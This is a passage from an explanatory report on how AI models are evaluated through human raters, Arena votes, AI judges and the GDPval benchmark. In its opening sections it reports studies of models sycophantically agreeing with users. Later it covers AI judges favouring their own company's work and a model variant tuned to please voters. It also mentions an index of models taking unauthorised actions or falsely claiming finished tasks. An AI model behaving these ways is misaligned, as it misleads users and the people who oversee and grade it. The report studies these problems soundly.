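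Other tests produce rankings that partly match. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far a model's stated confidence in a claim shifts with the opinion implied by the prompt. Scores for the leading models ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' advice on conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most. Many models flattered users more over personal conflicts than workplace ones.

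OpenAI suspected in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before questions designed to elicit agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7.0 points on average, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The users were invented, and real memory is less complete and orderly than these profiles, so the effect in ordinary use could be smaller.

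### Project Lily

OpenAI now pays people to look for sycophancy in ChatGPT's answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, described the programme using leaked instructions, internal messages and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors read conversations between ChatGPT and its users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies.

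According to the instructions, replies should be helpful, accurate, natural and "appropriately warm". Contractors mark replies down for sycophancy and for presenting ChatGPT as human. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which covers the same investigation, adds that ChatGPT may say it found some information, but not "I know what that's like" or "as a chef, I like to...". Contractors also look for condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing.

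Contractors are better placed to judge flattery than users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because the flattery isn't aimed at them and their instructions name it as a fault. But they have only the user's side of the story, so it can be hard to tell whether sympathy is deserved. The instructions on warmth and sycophancy can also conflict, since the two can look alike. One reviewer complained that the rules keep changing and often clash. Project Lily does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, so a warm reply that confirms a false belief could do well in its review of style. This limit suggests that other teams grade accuracy. If so, OpenAI has to combine the two sets of ratings, and the balance between them matters, as it did in April 2025.

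This work can expose users' personal information to contractors. Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which can include where the person lives and what they have used ChatGPT for. OpenAI first passes the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to remove personal information. OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts. Contractors are instructed to escalate any personal information they find. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. OpenAI says it may use consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out, and Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers.

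### Raters who use AI or choose at random

A second 404 Media report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), describes contractors losing their jobs for using AI to do this kind of work. Some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in the report. The rules forbid them to use AI, but one contractor said that people do it "all the time" and are constantly fired for it. Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. That contractor said they had found no joy in the job and had "just needed a little boost".

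On OpenAI's projects, some contractors also check other contractors' work. Their instructions forbid Grammarly and AI translation. They also forbid AI detectors such as GPTZero because these are unreliable, so checkers look for an overall pattern of signs, including repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Checkers must not tell contractors which signs they noticed, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

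Two of the contractors who spoke to 404 Media worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor replied that it hires experts for their judgement, strictly prohibits using language models to complete projects, and invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said that when it confirms someone has used AI for a task, "we immediately remove them from the project".

Another contractor has worked on models for various AI companies, though the report does not identify this person as working for OpenAI. The contractor admitted to either paying no attention and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, with hundreds of other people rating too.

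A rough calculation supports that doubt as far as one person is concerned. Suppose careful raters agree with each other on 73% of pairs, about the rate among OpenAI's paid raters in 2022. If a share s of labels is random, two labels on the same pair are both careful with probability (1 − s)², and otherwise agree half the time. The agreement rate is therefore

0.5 + 0.23 × (1 − s)²

A rater who always picks the answer a careful rater would reject does twice as much damage, because each of their labels cancels a careful one. In that case, (1 − s) becomes (1 − 2s).

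| Share of bad labels | Agreement if they are random | Agreement if they are sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% |
| 5% | 71% | 69% |
| 10% | 69% | 65% |
| 20% | 65% | 58% |

One saboteur among several hundred raters would hardly change the agreement rate. A developer can make up for random labels by buying more. If 10% of the labels are random, the developer needs about 23% more labels to estimate one model's lead over another with the same precision, and if 20% are random, about 56% more.

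Contractors who secretly use AI are harder to catch by checking agreement between raters, because they can raise it. Suppose 20% of labels come from one chatbot that always gives the same verdict on a pair and agrees with careful people 73% of the time. Two labels on the same pair then agree 74% of the time, slightly more than before. A manager who dismisses the raters with the lowest agreement would remove the random clickers and keep the chatbot users. The developer would be paying human prices for AI labels, and the chatbot's biases would be recorded as human preferences. Tests of AI judges would also be less reliable, since a judge that seems to match people may partly be matching another AI.

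### What the reviewers earn

Project Lily pays more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK, for work that one reviewer called "very rote". Other rating work pays much less. Business Insider reported that Mercor ended a project called Musen and offered people a new one, Nova, at $16 an hour. One contractor who worked on both said that Nova paid $5 an hour less for the same tasks. Mercor told workers that their earnings would be steadier at the new rate. The company requires contractors to install time-tracking software, according to Futurism. It pays contractors a total of more than $2 million a day, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated by Moneywise.

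At $50 an hour, a 15-minute Project Lily review would cost $12.50 in wages, almost 19 times Google's 2023 estimate for a human label. If the contractor ranked four replies, OpenAI would get six comparisons at about $2 each, along with a written critique. At Nova's rate, 15 minutes would cost $4.

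## Arena: ranking models by public votes

Arena is a public website where anyone can ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena, and developers now cite its leaderboard when they launch new models. Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, as people do when they rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs-up, but they compare models from different companies without knowing which company's answer they are reading.

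In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a site where a visitor types any prompt and two models answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. The researchers discard conversations that mention a model or its maker by name.

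### From votes to a ranking

Arena ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to train reward models, except that each model gets one score, not each answer. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong model therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one, and two models that have never met can be compared through shared opponents. Arena reports the scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where

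P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

and the gap is A's score minus B's. A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. In late October 2026 the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527.5 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 27th with about 1480, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. The formula implies that a voter comparing the two would still prefer the answer from the model in 27th place 43% of the time.

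Small gaps take many votes to confirm. If two models meet n times, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 0.5/√n. For a win rate of 51.44% to be 1.96 standard errors above 50%, the usual test of significance,

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0144)² ≈ 4,600

Even then, the test would detect the difference only half the time, because the observed win rate is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,500 votes. Arena also spreads each model's votes over many opponents, so comparing two models combines the errors in both scores, which doubles the requirement to about 19,000 votes for each model.

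The published margins of error roughly match this calculation, which predicts about ±6.8 points after 10,000 votes. LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1508.7 ± 6.8 after 10,322 votes and Gemini 4 Argon at 1517.2 ± 6.6 after 10,083. With more votes, the published margins shrink more slowly than the formula predicts, so separating two models 10 points apart may take 25,000 to 30,000 votes each.

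The founders' ranking rule accounts for this uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The intervals for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon overlap, so under this rule they would have tied for first on the 22 October leaderboard, despite being 8.5 points apart.

### Voters compared with experts

Chiang and colleagues compared voters' judgements with those of two experts on 160 battles from each of two match-ups, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama 2 13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who did not know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with individual experts 73 to 83% of the time, while the two experts agreed with each other 90% of the time on the first match-up and 79% on the second.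 The researchers attribute most of the disagreement between experts to questions with no single right answer, and most of the remaining gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was far ahead in both match-ups, with win rates of 83 to 89% among the experts. Someone who voted for GPT-4-Turbo every time without reading the answers would have agreed with each expert more often than the real voters did. The test is good evidence that the public can identify a clear winner, but little evidence of how well it can rank models a few points apart.

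The voters' errors also made GPT-4-Turbo's lead look smaller. It beat Llama 2 13B 81% of the time when voters judged and 88% when experts did, which corresponds to rating leads of about 250 and 350 points.

Surge AI, which sells human labels and competes with Arena for customers, is much more critical. It says it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, and that voters choose answers that look impressive over correct ones. One winning answer contained a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Random voting would produce about the same rate of disagreement, which is hard to reconcile with Chiang and colleagues' results unless Surge reviewed much closer contests or applied a different standard. If voters do share a preference for impressive-looking answers, it could change the order of the models, which random errors would not.

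### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced a correction called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that it adds four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β (beta) is a model's strength. The four z terms measure how much the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and each γ (gamma) is how much voters reward that difference. The length term starts from the difference in length divided by the combined length, so twenty extra tokens count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

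Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. An increase of one unit on the normalised length scale raises an even 50% win rate to 56%, equivalent to about 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers usually contain more lists.

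| Model | Rank on votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The correction resembles the one Dubois and colleagues devised for AI judges. LMSYS acknowledges that it cannot fully separate style from substance. For example, showing the steps in an answer to a reasoning question makes the answer both longer and better.

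LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later attempt to control for emoji and emotional tone as well. By October 2026, the style-controlled ranking was the default for text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard dropped style control in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's head of generative AI announced in a post that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the leaderboard (reproduced in Willison, 2025). That version was different from the one people could download.

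After users raised questions, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by Willison, the operators said they were updating their policies and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then ranked the downloadable version, which came about 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

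heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, despite its headline, that no rule specifically forbade customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". But nothing told readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Nobody had faked the votes, and voters really did prefer the experimental version's answers. The gap between the two versions therefore also shows how far a developer can raise a score by tuning a model to please Arena's voters.

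### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of about 2 million battles and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began investigating because the site seemed to show one of those models less often than its rivals.

Singh and colleagues' main finding was that companies could privately test unreleased models by entering them under code names, seeing how voters responded, and publishing only the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Including the leaderboard for questions about images, Meta had 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

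Access to data was also unequal. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licences or undisclosed training shared 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. This matters because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt voters send it, and many prompts recur. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

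To estimate how useful this data is, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and used GPT-4o to compare the version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
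|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the score fell slightly. Some of the gain may still have been useful, since Arena's prompts come from real people, who benefit from better answers.

The audit also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score depends on old votes, while the questions keep changing. For example, English fell from over 80% of prompts in 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model before the mix of tasks changed produced a different ranking.

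### Why the best of many equal models looks better

Suppose a company tests 27 identical models, each with a true score of 1400. After 3,000 votes each, chance alone spreads their measured scores around 1400 with a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The company publishes the highest, which on average will be

1400 + 2.0 × 6.3 ≈ 1413

The factor is 2.0 because the highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The table gives the resulting overstatement in points.

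| Identical models tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising, but a company that could choose between the two scores would publish the higher one.

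Their simulation of private testing produced much larger gains, which the paper gives as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Luck alone cannot produce either figure when each variant has 3,000 votes. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, an objection the site's operators raise in *Feedback on Figure 7*. If 20 variants differ enough for the best to score 50 points above average, about 47 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like it.

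The top model on a leaderboard probably owes some of its score to luck, even if each company enters only one model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 AI benchmarks and estimated that luck had raised the leader's score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, the data were insufficient to distinguish the leader from at least one other model.

### Arena's reply and what it changed

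Arena replied to the audit that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine such models. Arena estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. This gain shrinks as new votes come in after release. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 9,000 votes will reduce the error to about 3 points.

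Arena also said that open models had received 40.9% of the battles, not the 8.8% it took from the paper. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the other downloadable models brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena's objection to the 112% gain is stronger, because an AI judge produced that result on a fixed set of prompts and nobody measured the effect on Arena's own votes.

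Arena's estimate of the effect of luck looks about right but does not settle the argument over private testing. Arena holds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a company that tests 27 variants will find the one that Arena's voters like most, and may then outrank a rival that entered only one model, even if the rival's models are better. Willison was disappointed that the operators' first response skipped this point. He argued that letting companies hide their other scores encourages them to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of useful information.

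Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena offered neither in its reply, but promised to mark retired models and label some scores provisional. Since September 2025, Arena has tagged any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. That month Arena also began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

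### Arena in late 2026

Arena is now a business. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of model performance based on feedback from Arena's users. By June 2026 the service was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures invested $200 million in Arena in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

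Arena is free to use, so much of its income comes from the developers it ranks. This could matter even if payment never affects a score, because a developer that buys a detailed account of what voters liked will know better how to please them. Singh and colleagues had already objected that large companies had too much of this advantage.

The number of votes has grown. In LLM Reference's late-October list, the vote counts for 19 recent models add up to about 520,000. Each vote counts towards both models being compared, so the total represents at least 260,000 separate votes, more than the site had collected in total by January 2024. Some votes now come from people who did not set out to compare models. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the results. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the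 same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena corrects for both biases by adding terms to its formula, as it does for style.

Arena has also added specialised leaderboards, including ones for eight occupational fields and an Expert board based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. Other leaderboards don't rely only on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks, using signs such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. The Alignment Index, which followed in October, measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

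### Whether the ranking still tracks quality

How voters rank two models relative to each other seems stable over time, even though voters' standards rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions had not changed. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend. For developers training on old votes, choices between two answers may therefore be more reliable than judgments that an answer is acceptable, which may reflect an outdated standard.

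A stable preference does not necessarily measure ability. Cao and colleagues found that an AI judge that is very good at picking correct answers can still often disagree with Arena's voters. Different Arena leaderboards also favour different models. OpenAI's models took several of the top places on the Alignment Index when it opened, but GPT-6.1 Sol ranked only 27th for text that month.

The text leaderboard also shows surprisingly little difference between some old and new models. According to IT之家's summary for the week to 22 November 2026, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503 points, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, both released after Opus 4.6, scored 1482 and 1491 in October.

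One possible reason is that many prompts are too easy to reveal differences between strong models. Chiang and colleagues saw this in 2024, when they had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. The Expert leaderboard reduces this problem by using harder prompts, but it relies on voters being able to tell which answer to a difficult question is better.

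## GDPval: professionals compare finished work

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals judge a model's work in their own occupation. The model produces a piece of work, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet, and a professional compares it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the name comes from gross domestic product because the tasks are drawn from the parts of the economy that contribute most to it.

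### The tasks and the comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers took the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the occupations with the highest total pay that consist mainly of computer work. They recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten. Each professional turned a piece of their own work into a task, with a written request, any files needed, and the finished product. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation. A professional needs almost seven hours on average to complete one of the published tasks.

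In one task, a sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plot as a PDF. It must show where five musicians' microphones, amplifiers and loudspeakers go, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The drummer, for example, needs a loudspeaker diagonally in front, at about ten o'clock. A working technician is more likely than a layperson to notice a missing cable, though either could judge whether the diagram looks tidy. Other tasks call for slide decks, engineering drawings, audio or video.

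The graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their rankings. The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised a model's work might have marked it down for that reason.

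When OpenAI launched GDPval, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as better than or as good as the human expert's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Results also varied widely by format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of the time on PowerPoint presentations but only 14% on plain text.

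Some of the losses were easy to prevent. Stray black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. When Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

### How often the experts agree

When two experts graded the same piece of work, they agreed 70.8% of the time. OpenAI also built an automated grader, an AI judge based on GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Both figures give partial credit for ties:

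agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

H₁ and H₂ are the two graders' verdicts, each scored 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If one grader prefers the model's work and the other calls a tie, their verdicts count as half an agreement.

The automated grader's 65.7% agreement with experts means little without the experts' 70.8% agreement with each other. If experts agreed with each other 95% of the time, a grader at 65.7% would be making many mistakes that a person would not. But experts often disagree with each other, so even an excellent grader will often disagree with the expert it is compared with. The experts' agreement rate shows how well another expert would do, which is the standard a substitute has to meet.

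It is not a ceiling, however. On the assumptions used earlier for ordinary raters, and ignoring ties, an agreement rate of 70.8% means that each expert is right 82% of the time. A perfect grader would therefore agree with an expert 82% of the time. If the automated grader is right with probability q, its agreement with an expert is

0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.657

which gives a q of about 0.74. On these assumptions the grader is wrong on 26% of pairs and an expert on 18%, so a gap of 5 points in agreement corresponds to almost half as many errors again.

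Agreement also varies by model, which the average doesn't show. Experts agreed most about weak models, whose work they could easily tell from a professional's. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so two graders who ignored the files and picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time would agree on 78% of pairs. For a model that wins half the time, graders who picked the human's work at random half the time would agree on 50%. The experts' agreement about the strongest models, where the ranking is most in doubt, is therefore probably below the 71% average.

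OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading. Some required the internet, which the grader could not use, and three were software tasks in languages other than Python. The grader also had trouble with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts could make a document look different than its author intended. The 65.7% figure excludes these 12 tasks, so it does not cover the work the grader was least able to judge.

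The grader agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with one another when it judged models from companies other than OpenAI, but it did worse on capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to the tendency of AI judges to favour their own answers. Closely matched work cannot fully explain the difference, because the strongest model tested was Claude, which is not an OpenAI model. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading.

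### What an expert comparison costs

Experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Patwardhan and colleagues costed this time at the median wage for each occupation, which averages about $47 an hour:

109 / 60 × $47.30 ≈ $86

This estimate is almost 130 times Google's 2023 figure of $0.67 for a human label on a short summary. It is probably too low, because experienced professionals earn more than the median. At $150 an hour, the comparison would cost $273.

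To measure a win rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 385 comparisons

These comparisons would take about 700 hours and cost $33,000 at $86 per comparison, or $105,000 at $150 an hour. A second comparison on the same task should be cheaper because the expert already knows the files. But repeated comparisons on one task provide less new information, and there are only 220 public tasks.

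OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 in all. If each took as long as a first grading, they would cost $86 apiece, or $170,000 per model. The margin of error would be 2.2 percentage points if all 1,980 were independent, and 6.6 points if the nine verdicts on each task were always the same. Buying 100,000 comparisons as training labels at the same rate would cost $8.6 million.

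Checking is also a large part of the cost of using a model at work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time a person needs to do the task. For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert alone. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person, but the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast. With these figures, a model has to win at least 28% of the time to save any time at all.

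The calculation leaves out the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. They most often rated the losing work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

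### GDPval-AA: AI judges and a rating scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA, with an AI judge instead of human graders. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works through the 220 public tasks in up to 250 steps, with a web browser and a computer for running code. The judge then sees the request, the reference files and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random, and decides which submission is better.

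For each comparison, the system picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Gemini judges any task that includes audio or video. The first version used only Gemini 3 Pro, which Artificial Analysis said it had tested for bias towards Gemini's own work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

The results go into a rating like Arena's. The current version, 2.1, fits the ratings with a formula called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes choose the worse submission. In its standard form,

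P(judge picks A) = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

where s is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that A wins and q is the judge's reliability. If s is 0.8 and q is 0.9, the judge picks A 74% of the time. Without the correction, A's lead would look smaller than it is, as GPT-4-Turbo's did with Arena's voters. The correction works only for random errors and cannot remove a preference that the judges share.

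Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600 and rates other models relative to it. The table gives the best rating for each of several leading models in late November 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*.

| Model | Developer | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 1857 | ±25 |
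| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1809 | ±24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1733 | ±24 |

The first five models are too close to rank with confidence. Opus 5.5's lead over the DeepSeek model, which has 1600 points, is much clearer and implies that Opus would win about 82% of comparisons between the two.

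Using an AI judge instead of experts makes the test much cheaper. At an assumed $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a judge that reads 100,000 tokens of files and writes 5,000 costs 25 cents per comparison, instead of $86. Artificial Analysis can therefore add new models soon after release and run the same model at several settings.

GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, so its ratings cannot show whether any of them does better work than a professional. Its judges are also models, and they may miss things a professional would notice, such as a drummer's loudspeaker in the wrong place on a stage plot. OpenAI's agreement figure of 65.7% does not show that these judges are reliable, because it applies to a different grader and to comparisons between a model's work and a person's.

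A judge may also favour models from its own company. Suppose two submissions are equally good and a judge picks the one from its own company's model 60% of the time. If that judge decided every comparison, the favoured model would gain about 70 rating points. If it decided a third of them, and the other two judges were neutral, the model would win 53.3% overall and gain about 23 points. The panel removes two-thirds of the bias in this example, but the remaining 23 points are more than the gap between first and third place in the table.

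The judging panel includes models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but none from Meta or Kimi. The ranking doesn't prove that this helped Anthropic, and none of OpenAI's models is in the top 15. Artificial Analysis checked a different panel, which grades legal work, and found minimal bias towards the judges' own model families. A developer worried about a particular model's result could recalculate the ratings without the verdicts of the judge from that model's family.

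Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index of model ability in version 5.0, though it still publishes the ratings. Among the index's tests of office work, AA-Briefcase now has the largest weight. The company designed it around projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files.

### What a win rate near human level means

A model can match or beat professionals in half of all comparisons and still lose more often than it wins. For example, a model that wins 40%, ties 10% and loses 50% has a combined win and tie rate of 50%. Counting each tie as half a win would lower its score to 45%.

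Experts' mistakes matter less near the middle of the scale than at the ends. If each expert is right 82% of the time and there are no ties, a model whose work is truly better on a share s of tasks will have a win rate of

0.82s + 0.18(1 − s)

When s is 50%, the win rate is also 50%. A win rate of 39% corresponds to an s of 33%, and 70% to an s of 81%. A model that was better on every task would win only 82% of the time. The formula can't produce GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5%, because no value of s gives a win rate that low. Experts must make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is clearly worse, so these conversions are only rough.

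A model could win half of its comparisons with professionals in two ways. Its work could be so close to the professional's that experts are guessing, or it could be clearly better on half the tasks and clearly worse on the rest. An employer could use the first kind of model for almost any task, but would need to know which tasks to give the second. Agreement between experts helps distinguish the two, because it would be near 50% for the first kind and much higher for the second. An overall agreement rate of 71% across several models is not enough to show which kind a particular model is, but Claude's results on slides and plain text suggest that Claude was closer to the second.

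Some of the disagreement may also come from taste. Graders considered style and appearance as well as correctness, and two good lawyers may prefer different memos. In that case, a model could win more often by suiting the majority's taste, without making fewer mistakes.

GDPval's win rates apply to tasks that someone has already defined. Its requests explain what is wanted and include the necessary files, whereas people at work often have to figure out what is wanted and find the files themselves. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average by leaving out details such as where to find data.

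OpenAI still uses GDPval but does not report a result for every new model. It gave none for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026. In December 2026, OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared gains on the benchmark with how much businesses use its models. Departments tended to increase their use of OpenAI's most advanced models faster if GPT-5.6 had improved more at their kind of work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, so gains on GDPval account for about 12% of the variation in how fast use grew. With so few departments, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance about 15% of the time.

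## HealthBench and rubric rewards: grading by a list of criteria

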